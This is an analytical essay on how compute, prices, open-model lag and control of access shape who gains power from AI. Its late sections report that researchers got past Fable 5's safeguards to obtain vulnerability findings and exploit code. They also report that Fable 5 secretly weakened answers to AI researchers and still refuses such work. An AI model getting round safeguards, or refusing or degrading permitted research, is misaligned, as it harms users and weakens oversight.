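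Ord also allows for an exception. Someone who needs a very good result on only a few tasks can concentrate a modest budget on them. His example is a criminal looking for help with a chemical or biological weapon, but the same applies to a patient with a rare disease or a town fighting one planning decision. The patient or the town may accept a four-day wait for the best available answer.

### Where the returns run out

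The most common objection to the sceptics' case is that returns to compute diminish. They plainly do for a single agent working on a single task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined METR's data on how much it cost several 2025 models to complete software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, which comes to about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one. It needed almost 25 times the money for a task less than three times as long, so task length grew roughly as spending to the power of 0.3.

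(Ord suspects that the chart overstated the prices of OpenAI's models. If it overstated them all by the same factor, the exponent would not change.)

Every model's curve in the chart eventually flattened out. Ord counts a model as saturated when spending 10% more lengthens the tasks it can manage by only 1%, which is an exponent of 0.1. At that exponent, 625,000 times as much compute yields less than four times the output. If most tasks worked like that, Amodei would have much less reason to worry about whoever has the most chips.

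Whether performance on a task levels off early seems to depend partly on how easily somebody can check the answers. METR's note quotes work by Brown and colleagues (2024), who had models attempt the same problems repeatedly. Where software could verify the answers, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. Without automatic checking, the usual ways of choosing the best answer, such as majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

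This helps explain why the single-copy tasks need only one copy, but it also means that code repair belongs partly with the volume tasks. No program can verify that legal advice is sound, so a thousand drafts help little more than a few unless a lawyer reads them all. But a programmer repairing her own code can test each attempt, so extra copies do help her, and a rich firm can repair more thoroughly than she can.

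Even with a checker, the returns from more tries can be poor. METR's note also cites AlphaCode, an early programming system that solved over 15% of its problems with 1,000 tries at each and over 30% with a million. A thousand times as many tries roughly doubled the success rate, so the rate again grew as about the 0.1 power of the number of tries.

This offers small users limited comfort, partly because further gains can still be valuable after scores level off. METR observes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. A bank would pay a great deal for the last few points of accuracy in its payment system, and the second-best laboratory in a patent race may get nothing.

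Diminishing returns on one task do not stop an owner from doing more tasks. Suppose a server with eight chips can read 10,000 documents an hour. Its owner can then read 240,000 a day, enough for a newsroom to search a large leaked archive in a week. The owner of 5 million chips can read 150 billion a day, enough to go through the daily messages of a whole country. Each document is a separate job, so output grows almost in proportion to the number of chips (b is close to 1), even at the largest scale. Open weights give the newsroom a power it never had, but only a very large owner can watch everybody, and that is the capacity to fear when it comes to coercive and political power.

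### Political persuasion

Persuasion looks like a contest, since rival campaigns compete for the same voters. If bigger models were much more persuasive, the owners of the largest ones would have an advantage that nobody could match with a laptop. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the later ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

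The experiments varied the models' size and training but not the number of chips running each model, so they do not measure b. They do compare a large developer's capabilities with those available to anyone.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, percentage points | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.59 | A few large developers |
| A prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | Anyone |
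| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, in open models | 2.32 | Anyone with a model that can score the drafts |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 | OpenAI |

Adding a single sentence to the prompt increased persuasion more than using ten times the training compute did. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that is small enough to run on a laptop, shifted opinions by about 6 points on its own. When the researchers had it write several replies at every turn and sent the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive, the shift rose to about 9 points. That was at least as large as the shift from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model.

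This is good evidence that persuasion does not require the largest model, but weaker evidence that small groups can do without large companies. The scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's paid service on 56,283 earlier conversations. A small campaign would have to collect similar data or find somebody willing to share it. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations would be easier, but it produced no significant gain. The method also uses at least 12 times as much inference per reply, though with such a small model that is still little computation.

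Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a developer with a private training method could gain an advantage in influencing public opinion, since the largest difference in persuasiveness they found was between two versions of GPT-4o. They also warn that people with little money could build a persuasive model without the safeguards that large developers impose.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 listeners, that compared more recent AI models with human persuaders. The models beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 percentage points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The AI also raised more than three times as much in real donations to a charity as professional canvassers did.

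Much of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length and gave the debaters eight hours of coaching, the gap disappeared. One copy of a capable model can write 294 words in seconds, so a small campaign can have the same advantage over a human debater as a rich campaign can.

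Neither set of experiments had two rival AIs trying to persuade the same listener. The results show how far a persuader can move someone who hears one side, but they provide little evidence about m, which concerns what happens when both sides have AI. If two campaigns use equally good models, their efforts may largely cancel out, or the campaign that talks to more people may win.

Talking to more people takes little compute. Suppose a server with eight chips can hold 100 conversations at once. The conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes on average, so the server could hold 16,000 a day and a million in about two months. At $3 per chip per hour, the rent would be $36,000, which a local political party could raise.

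Finding a million people who will discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes is much harder. The participants in the 2025 experiments were paid volunteers, and the researchers call the difficulty of getting such attention outside a survey a critical bottleneck. The companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. An owner who changed how such a service answered political questions would not need extra chips or have to recruit anyone, and a rival with the same weights but no users could not respond the same way. A single copy of the model is therefore enough to persuade someone in a conversation, but persuading many people also requires access to an audience, which is scarce.

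### Human review, physical steps and waste

Extra compute speeds up only the parts of a project that computers do. If a fifth of a project consists of steps that nobody can shorten, such as growing cells or waiting for a regulator, then even unlimited compute can make the whole project at most five times as fast (this is Amdahl's law). The owner of 5 million chips would finish a 100-day project in 20 days, which is a serious advantage but far less than a factor of 625,000.

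Human review is already a bottleneck in mathematics, which has no laboratories. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, another test of AI mathematics, in which models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The organisers needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, and they will need them again for every new system. Lean removes the need to check each line by hand, but mathematicians still have to understand a proof before they can use its ideas. In September, they had only begun to understand Astra's five solutions.

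A large owner can get round some of this by running many projects side by side, each with its own reviewers and laboratories, but that takes money and staff as well as chips. METR's note suggests that spending on people is often the better use of the money. On most tasks today, AI agents do better than people on a small budget, but people do better on a large one because their output keeps rising as they put in more hours. When more inference stops helping, a rich organisation can hire experts and a small one usually cannot, so wealth may preserve an advantage that chips alone would not.

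Large owners also waste some of their scale. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In Epoch's attempts, Astra produced 14 successful proofs or disproofs, but they covered only five problems and, on a first look, contained about nine distinct arguments. Large companies also waste effort when teams duplicate each other's work and managers protect failing projects. A small group with one good idea can beat them, as start-ups often do.

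This objection is sound for comparisons between a medium-sized firm and a large one, but it is weak against the gap in the worked example. An owner who wasted 99.9% of its 5 million chips would still have 5,000 left and, at b = 0.5, would do 25 times as much as the small owner. A low exponent can close the gap, while waste closes it only partly.

### Customers, data, law and force

Suppose two insurers run the same model on the same number of chips, but one has the claims records of 20 million people and the other has those of 20,000. Free access to the model's weights does not reduce the larger insurer's advantage, and may increase it, because that insurer can now learn more from records it could previously use only in part.

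*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how one company can at once own the cloud, develop the model, build it into office software, reach users through its operating system, and collect data that improves the next version. A customer who has adapted its files, procedures and staff training to that system will find it costly to leave, even if an equally good model is free. Competing models may also depend on the same cloud or reach people through the same platform, so a choice of models does not guarantee independence.

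His article reviews other people's research and does not measure how strong these effects are. Some of the barriers are also lower than they look. Cursor took business from GitHub Copilot despite starting with no customer base, and a good product can attract its own users and data.

Legal authority and physical force are harder to build from nothing. A model can draft an arrest warrant, but only a court can issue one, and police officers have to carry it out. At present the owners of compute are also restrained, because they too have to persuade officials, judges and soldiers. That restraint would weaken if AI began to replace those people.

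Rules can also change whether a task needs one copy of a model or many. A tenant needs only one copy of a competent model to answer an eviction notice. But if the landlord may file as many motions as its computers can write, the outcome depends on who can spend more, and the tenant will probably lose. If the court limits the number of motions, one copy is enough again, and the tenant's free model may be as good as the landlord's.

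## Does the falling cost of AI let small actors catch up?

Any given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper, so a tenants' association that can't afford a capable model this year may well be able to afford the same one next year. But landlords also get the lower prices, and the largest AI developers reach each new level before anyone else. Whether small actors catch up depends on how fast prices fall, how soon strong models become public, and what the leaders can do with their head start.

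### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Developers find algorithms that reach the same answer with less calculation, and they can distil a large, expensive model into a small, cheap one. Chip makers sell more calculation per dollar. Competition also forces sellers to accept lower profit margins.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gives the cost of running the whole test. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics.

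Competition among hosts keeps the price of open models close to the cost of computing, so Gundlach and colleagues use that price as a rough guide to technical progress. It fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science questions and 4.7 on the mathematics. Better chips explain a factor of about 1.4, which leaves slightly more than 3 for better algorithms, including distillation. Prices across all models fell faster than those of open models alone, by a further factor of 1.2 a year on science and 2.5 on mathematics, probably at least partly because of competition.

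Some causes of the falling cost will last longer than others. Chips and algorithms may improve for many years, but a seller can give up its profit margin only once.

### How fast are prices falling?

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling differ widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI had most recently fallen 13-fold in a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a fall of about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7.

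Zhu estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. To get this figure, Zhu matched 21,024 advertised prices to the models' capability scores, which were built from 4,605 benchmark results. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that developers had trained on the questions, and leaving those out reduces the central estimate to about 30%.

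Much of the disagreement arises because the studies track different prices. Epoch tracks the lowest price for a fixed level of performance, across all models and settings, while Zhu estimates a typical price across everything on sale. A small user who shops around should do better than Zhu's estimate suggests. One who stays with the same model gains almost nothing, because the prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Sellers mostly left old prices alone and released better models at similar prices.

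How fast costs fall also depends on the level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving science scores in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost for the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above two modest thresholds, the median and the 75th percentile of models on sale in January 2025, and found factors of 1.6 and 2.3. The largest figures therefore tend to describe capabilities that were recently at the frontier and very expensive.

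A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. For one version of the index, the 95% interval ran from a fall of almost half per year to a more than fourfold rise. Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. Zhu adds that the new data can't be used to test Epoch's thirteenfold estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

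Gundlach and colleagues counted the tokens, so their factor of 5 to 10 is the better guide to the fall in the cost of finished work. However, it applies to exam questions. For software engineering, they had only 13 usable observations, too few to rule out the possibility that the cost didn't fall.

Prices may also fall more slowly than they have so far. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and sellers who can't meet demand have little reason to pass on their savings. Still, a capability near today's frontier will probably cost several times less in a year for a user willing to switch models.

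### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs can widen access without closing the gap. They adapted the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to training data. In their model, the performance p that an actor can reach depends on its investment i in training compute:

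p = f(i)

As chips and algorithms improve, the function f rises, with two results:

- Access effect: reaching a given level of performance takes less investment, so more actors can reach it.
- Performance effect: a given investment buys higher performance, so every actor improves, including the largest.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people could therefore afford to train a classifier that accurate, which is called the access effect. But anyone who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better one, which is called the performance effect.

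Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches it first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then all three have gained, but they remain in the same order, with the large developer far beyond X.

In this simple version, each actor's budget stays constant and actors use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax both assumptions. Small actors can avoid the cost of training by using openly released models, but growing budgets help the leaders. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Large developers also keep many of their algorithmic discoveries secret and sometimes design their own chips, so their rivals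 don't benefit from every gain in efficiency.

The same thing happens when people run models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. The best models are larger and reason for longer. Ord notes that over seven years, the number of parameters in leading systems grew 4,000-fold and the tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold.

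Suppose a research group can spend at most $100 to run the best model on some problem. A year later, an answer of the same quality costs $10 to $20, so the group can buy five to ten. But an answer from the new best model costs $300 to $1,800, which the group can't afford. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best capabilities could become concentrated in this way among users with large budgets.

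### A fixed budget against a growing one

If two actors pay the same price for AI, a fall in that price can't change the ratio between the amounts they buy. Suppose a charity spends $10,000 on AI every year, while a large company spends $10 million this year and increases its spending by 77% a year. A job costs $1 today, and the price falls by a factor of five each year.

| | Today | After one year | After three years |
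|---|---|---|---|
| Price per job | $1 | $0.20 | $0.008 |
| Jobs the charity can buy | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1.25 million |
| Jobs the company can buy | 10 million | 88.5 million | 6.9 billion |
| Company's jobs for each of the charity's | 1,000 | 1,770 | 5,545 |

After three years the charity can do 125 times as much as before, which may transform its work. Yet its capacity has fallen from a thousandth of the company's to less than a five-thousandth. The price affects both rows equally, so the ratio changed only because the company's budget grew.

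The 77% annual growth rate is an assumption, and a fairly high one to sustain for several years. The hyperscalers' capital spending quadrupled in about three years, or nearly 60% a year. At that rate, the company's advantage would still quadruple in three years. Diminishing returns reduce the effect. If output grows only as the square root of the number of jobs, the company's lead in output rises from 32 times to 74 times at 77% growth.

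Such growth can't continue indefinitely, because there is a limit to what investors and customers will pay. If the company's spending levelled off, its lead would stop growing but would not shrink. The charity could catch up only if its budget grew faster than the company's or the extra jobs stopped being useful.

### How far behind are open models?

An actor that can't train a frontier model has to wait until somebody releases one of similar quality. Epoch AI measured this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap in capability was eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

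Epoch generously counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the scores. Under a stricter rule that requires the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

The measured lag also depends on when counting starts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Epoch's lag is shorter than eight months because Epoch starts counting when closed models clearly surpass that level, not when one first reaches it.

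The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

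Several groups have examined GLM-5.2, which makes it useful for testing the measurements themselves. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), on a programmer's personal page, compared it with closed models on the Artificial Analysis index.

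| Source | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The same model was thus three to seven months behind, depending on the test. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. If the second explanation is right, open models may be further behind on long projects than on short tests, and most of the economic value probably lies in long projects.

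Other evidence also suggests that four months understates the lag. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from hosts running open models badly. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs. Epoch adds that closed developers don't always release their best models, so open models may be even further behind the ones those developers use themselves.

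It's unclear whether open models' lag is growing. AISI found that it had narrowed in cyber tasks. Epoch's average lag was three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, and has since risen to four. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one on the Arena leaderboard rose from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Overall, the best open models have stayed behind the frontier, but by less than a year and usually much less.

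People who want to run a model on their own computer have to wait longer than people who trust a host to run it, because the largest open models need several servers. According to Epoch's 2025 list, frontier performance fits on a consumer graphics card within a year. The lag could therefore be up to a year for people who run the model themselves, compared with about four months for those who use a host.

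### What a lag of four months costs

Suppose the length of the tasks that the best model can complete doubles every T months, where length means the time a skilled person would need. If another actor's model is L months behind, then:

leader's task length / follower's task length = 2^(L/T)

If the follower is four months behind the leader and the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, the leader's model can do tasks twice as long as the follower's. For example, when the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks, the follower's can do 8-hour ones.

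| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch's average for open models) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months (AISI's simulated attack) | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 months (upper end for a consumer card) | 8.0 | 3.3 |

A constant lag keeps the ratio constant, but the difference in hours grows. After another year of doubling every four months, the leader's model can do 128-hour tasks and the follower's 64-hour ones, so the gap has grown from one working day to eight. The follower's model can do 128-hour tasks four months later, but by then the leader's can do 256-hour ones.

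The same lag also matters more when progress is faster. If the doubling time halves to two months, a four-month lag means a ratio of 4. Judging whether a short, stable lag is reassuring therefore also requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. The formula assumes that open models lag by the same number of months on long tasks as on short ones, which AISI's results give some reason to doubt.

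### When the lag does no harm

When performance on a task has a ceiling, a lag eventually stops mattering. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and later improvements made little difference. School mathematics is a more recent example. RedMonk (2026) reports that both open and closed models effectively solved a standard set of such problems within 16 months of GPT-3.5's attempt in December 2022. Small models followed, with a 7-billion-parameter model scoring 15% in July 2023 and an 8-billion-parameter model scoring 93% in May 2026.

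A cheaper model that lags the frontier is often good enough for tasks within its abilities. AISI compared the costs of two models on cyber tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. A customer has no reason to pay for a frontier model on such tasks, and a small firm may get more done with the cheaper model because the same budget covers about 45 times as many tasks.

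Open models are becoming good enough for more kinds of work. The chip and AI analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. By August 2026, they write, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic annual revenue of over $65 billion. That seriously threatens a company that hoped to charge monopoly prices for ordinary programming.

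A model four months or even a year behind the leading ones is usually good enough for a tenant who wants to know what a lease means. The case for wide access is strongest for uses like this.

### When the lag decides the outcome

Pilz and colleagues note that in contests such as trading and law, even a small advantage can bring a large reward. A laboratory racing to patent a drug may likewise find it but earn nothing from it if the laboratory gets the AI it needs four months late.

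A short lead in AI is most worrying when it allows a first strike. Suppose a government's new model can find weaknesses in the systems that run a rival's power grid, four months before the rival has a model that can do the same. An attack might take a day. The rival's later progress won't help if it has lost its electricity, or if the attacker has used the four months to gain lasting access to its networks.

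AISI points out that the same lag can help defenders. If they have the best closed models while attackers wait for open ones, they have time to repair their systems. A longer lag is then safer, provided that those with early access defend everybody. AISI also warns against assuming that the lag will stay the same. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, and it says its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

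The lag could also decide the outcome if AI speeds up AI research. A leader could use its newest model to build the next one sooner, which shortens the doubling time T. At one month per doubling, a four-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 16. The lag might also grow, because followers would be doing their research with an older, slower model.

There are good reasons to doubt the extreme version of this. Followers would speed up too once they had a comparable model, and a proven result is easier to copy than to discover. Experiments would still need chips and time. But even a temporary advantage can do permanent damage if it lasts long enough for the leader to buy up the scarce chips, sign the largest customers or gain control over a government.

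### Could somebody stop the catching up?

The four-month lag is no law of nature. It depends partly on distillation and on developers' willingness to give their models away.

In distillation, a developer typically sends a strong model many questions, keeps the answers that look correct, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer pays mainly for the answers, not for the long search through failed attempts that the strong model's maker paid for to learn what a good answer looks like. Distillation is legitimate when a company shrinks its own model or has permission, but many providers' terms forbid using their outputs to build a competitor.

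Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much open developers rely on distillation. The security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If it is true, the distillation only partly succeeded, since CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2, which is older and weaker than both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

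Governments and providers can make distillation harder. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and a provider can close suspicious accounts or reveal less of a model's reasoning. But a provider can't stop copying completely while it sells answers to millions of customers, because a copier's questions may look like any other customer's. A crackdown would probably lengthen the lag, though nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

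An end to open releases would do more damage. If open models are four months behind and developers stop releasing them, the lag grows by a month every month and reaches 16 months after a year. If task length doubles every four months, the leading model's task length goes from twice that of the best open model to 16 times. China's draft licensing rules make an end to open releases a real possibility, although they might have little effect in practice.

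Access would still get cheaper during that year. Better chips alone would reduce the cost of running the old models by about 30%, and better software would reduce it further. Closed developers would probably keep selling cheap models. The largest monthly fall in Zhu's index came in September 2025, and almost two-thirds of it came from GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, two small closed models from OpenAI. But Gundlach and colleagues found that open models supplied much of the cheap and middle part of the market, so closed developers would face less pressure to keep their prices low. Small users would have to choose between an ageing open model that they could keep and a newer closed model that its owner could withdraw.

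## Who can take access away once people depend on it?

A company that builds its work around someone else's model gradually comes to depend on it. Programmers write software that calls the model, staff learn what it does well, and the company may stop hiring people for tasks the model does. Losing the model then can leave the company worse off than if it had never used it. So the power that access gives users depends partly on who can end that access, how quickly, and whether users can object.

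### Where somebody can cut access

Most people reach a model through several organisations, and any of them can stop serving a user. These organisations rely on different legal powers and give anywhere from six months' notice to none.

| Who | Power it relies on | Usual notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Contract and usage policies | Months for a planned retirement, little or none for a suspected breach | To the provider, then a court or arbitrator |
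| Cloud company | Rental contract | 90 days in two large SpaceX contracts, little or none for a suspected breach | To the company, then a court or arbitrator |
| Model-hosting site | Terms of use, copyright law | Often none | To the site |
| App store | Agreement with the app's developer | Often none for a breach of its rules | To the store's own reviewers |
| Payment firm | Contract with the seller | Varies, often short | To the firm |
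| Chip supplier | Freedom to refuse a sale | None needed | Rarely any, outside competition law |
| Government | Export controls, sanctions, bans | None in the Fable 5 case | To the courts, or by negotiation |

Model providers often withdraw access for routine reasons. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and several other models in its API, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for software maintainers. Programs that still call these models after the shutdown get an error message. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day, so a firm that paid to adapt GPT-5 to its own work loses the adapted model.

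Customers who move may also pay more. TecAdmin calculates that OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini is four times as expensive for input and 2.5 times as expensive for output. Customers could still save money if another new model, GPT-6 Luna, is good enough, because it costs less than GPT-5 mini did. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google instead planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December. Customers' software would keep working, but the answers, the speed and the bill would change.

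Providers retire old models partly because compute is scarce. OpenAI said that removing GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December would free compute for newer models, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Some users complained that no newer model was as good for writing or security research. These users can't keep GPT-5.6 running at their own expense, because OpenAI holds the weights.

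A provider can also make access worse without closing anyone's account. OpenAI's *Business Terms* require customers to follow its usage policies and any other guidelines it provides in writing. Anthropic at first secretly weakened its Fable 5 model's answers to people doing research on language models, the policy Konwinski objected to. The computer scientist Andrew Ng writes in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that Anthropic gave up the secrecy but that Fable 5 still refuses to use its latest capabilities to help AI researchers.

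Cloud companies can cut off the people who develop open models as well as those who use them. Reflection, a start-up that develops open models, rents chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre for $150 million a month. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 has the same notice period. If SpaceX ended Reflection's contract, people could keep any weights Reflection had already published but might wait much longer for the next ones.

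The other companies in the table have less complete control. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying, can delete a model's page, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights may be able to share them elsewhere. An app store can remove an app from most people's phones, but computer users can usually install software from another source. A payment firm can stop a small AI company from collecting money, which may force it to close, just as losing its servers would. A chip supplier can't normally switch off chips it has sold, but it can refuse new orders and stop updating the software the chips need.

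### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cyber security programme.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order under national security export controls. Under American export law, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as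 abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, although the government hadn't ordered it to shut out Americans, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. It did so because the order took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Business customers would have been especially difficult to check, since one API account may serve a whole company, and a foreign employee may use the model through an internal tool without logging in to Anthropic.

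All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, so many customers had another model to use that evening. Companies whose software automatically switched to the newest Claude model had more work to do. The National Law Review advised them to find every tool that might call Fable 5, including through an alias or another company's service.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, which was that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic denied that this was unusually dangerous. In its tests, weaker models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching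 that result. But if the result is right, the order took very little away from attackers, who could use other models, including open ones that nobody can recall.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that they included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, whereas *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, in the same newsletter as Ng's letter, mentions only government organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations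 while Anthropic negotiated access for its remaining partners at home and abroad.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says that it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but that it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic also made four commitments:

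- It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will promptly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up dedicated teams and provide a significant amount of compute for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers.

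Testing models before release may well be sensible, but Anthropic made these promises after the government had taken its newest products off the market. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Officials and Anthropic then negotiated the return of access, and ordinary customers had no formal part in the talks. The organisations that the government selected got Mythos 5 back five days before the public got Fable 5.

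### OpenAI and Cursor

Private companies can also use access against each other. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, the coding tool that had taken customers from GitHub Copilot. Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, and proposed a cutoff date of 12 November, 76 days away. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided. It would not supply Cursor with any new models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra.

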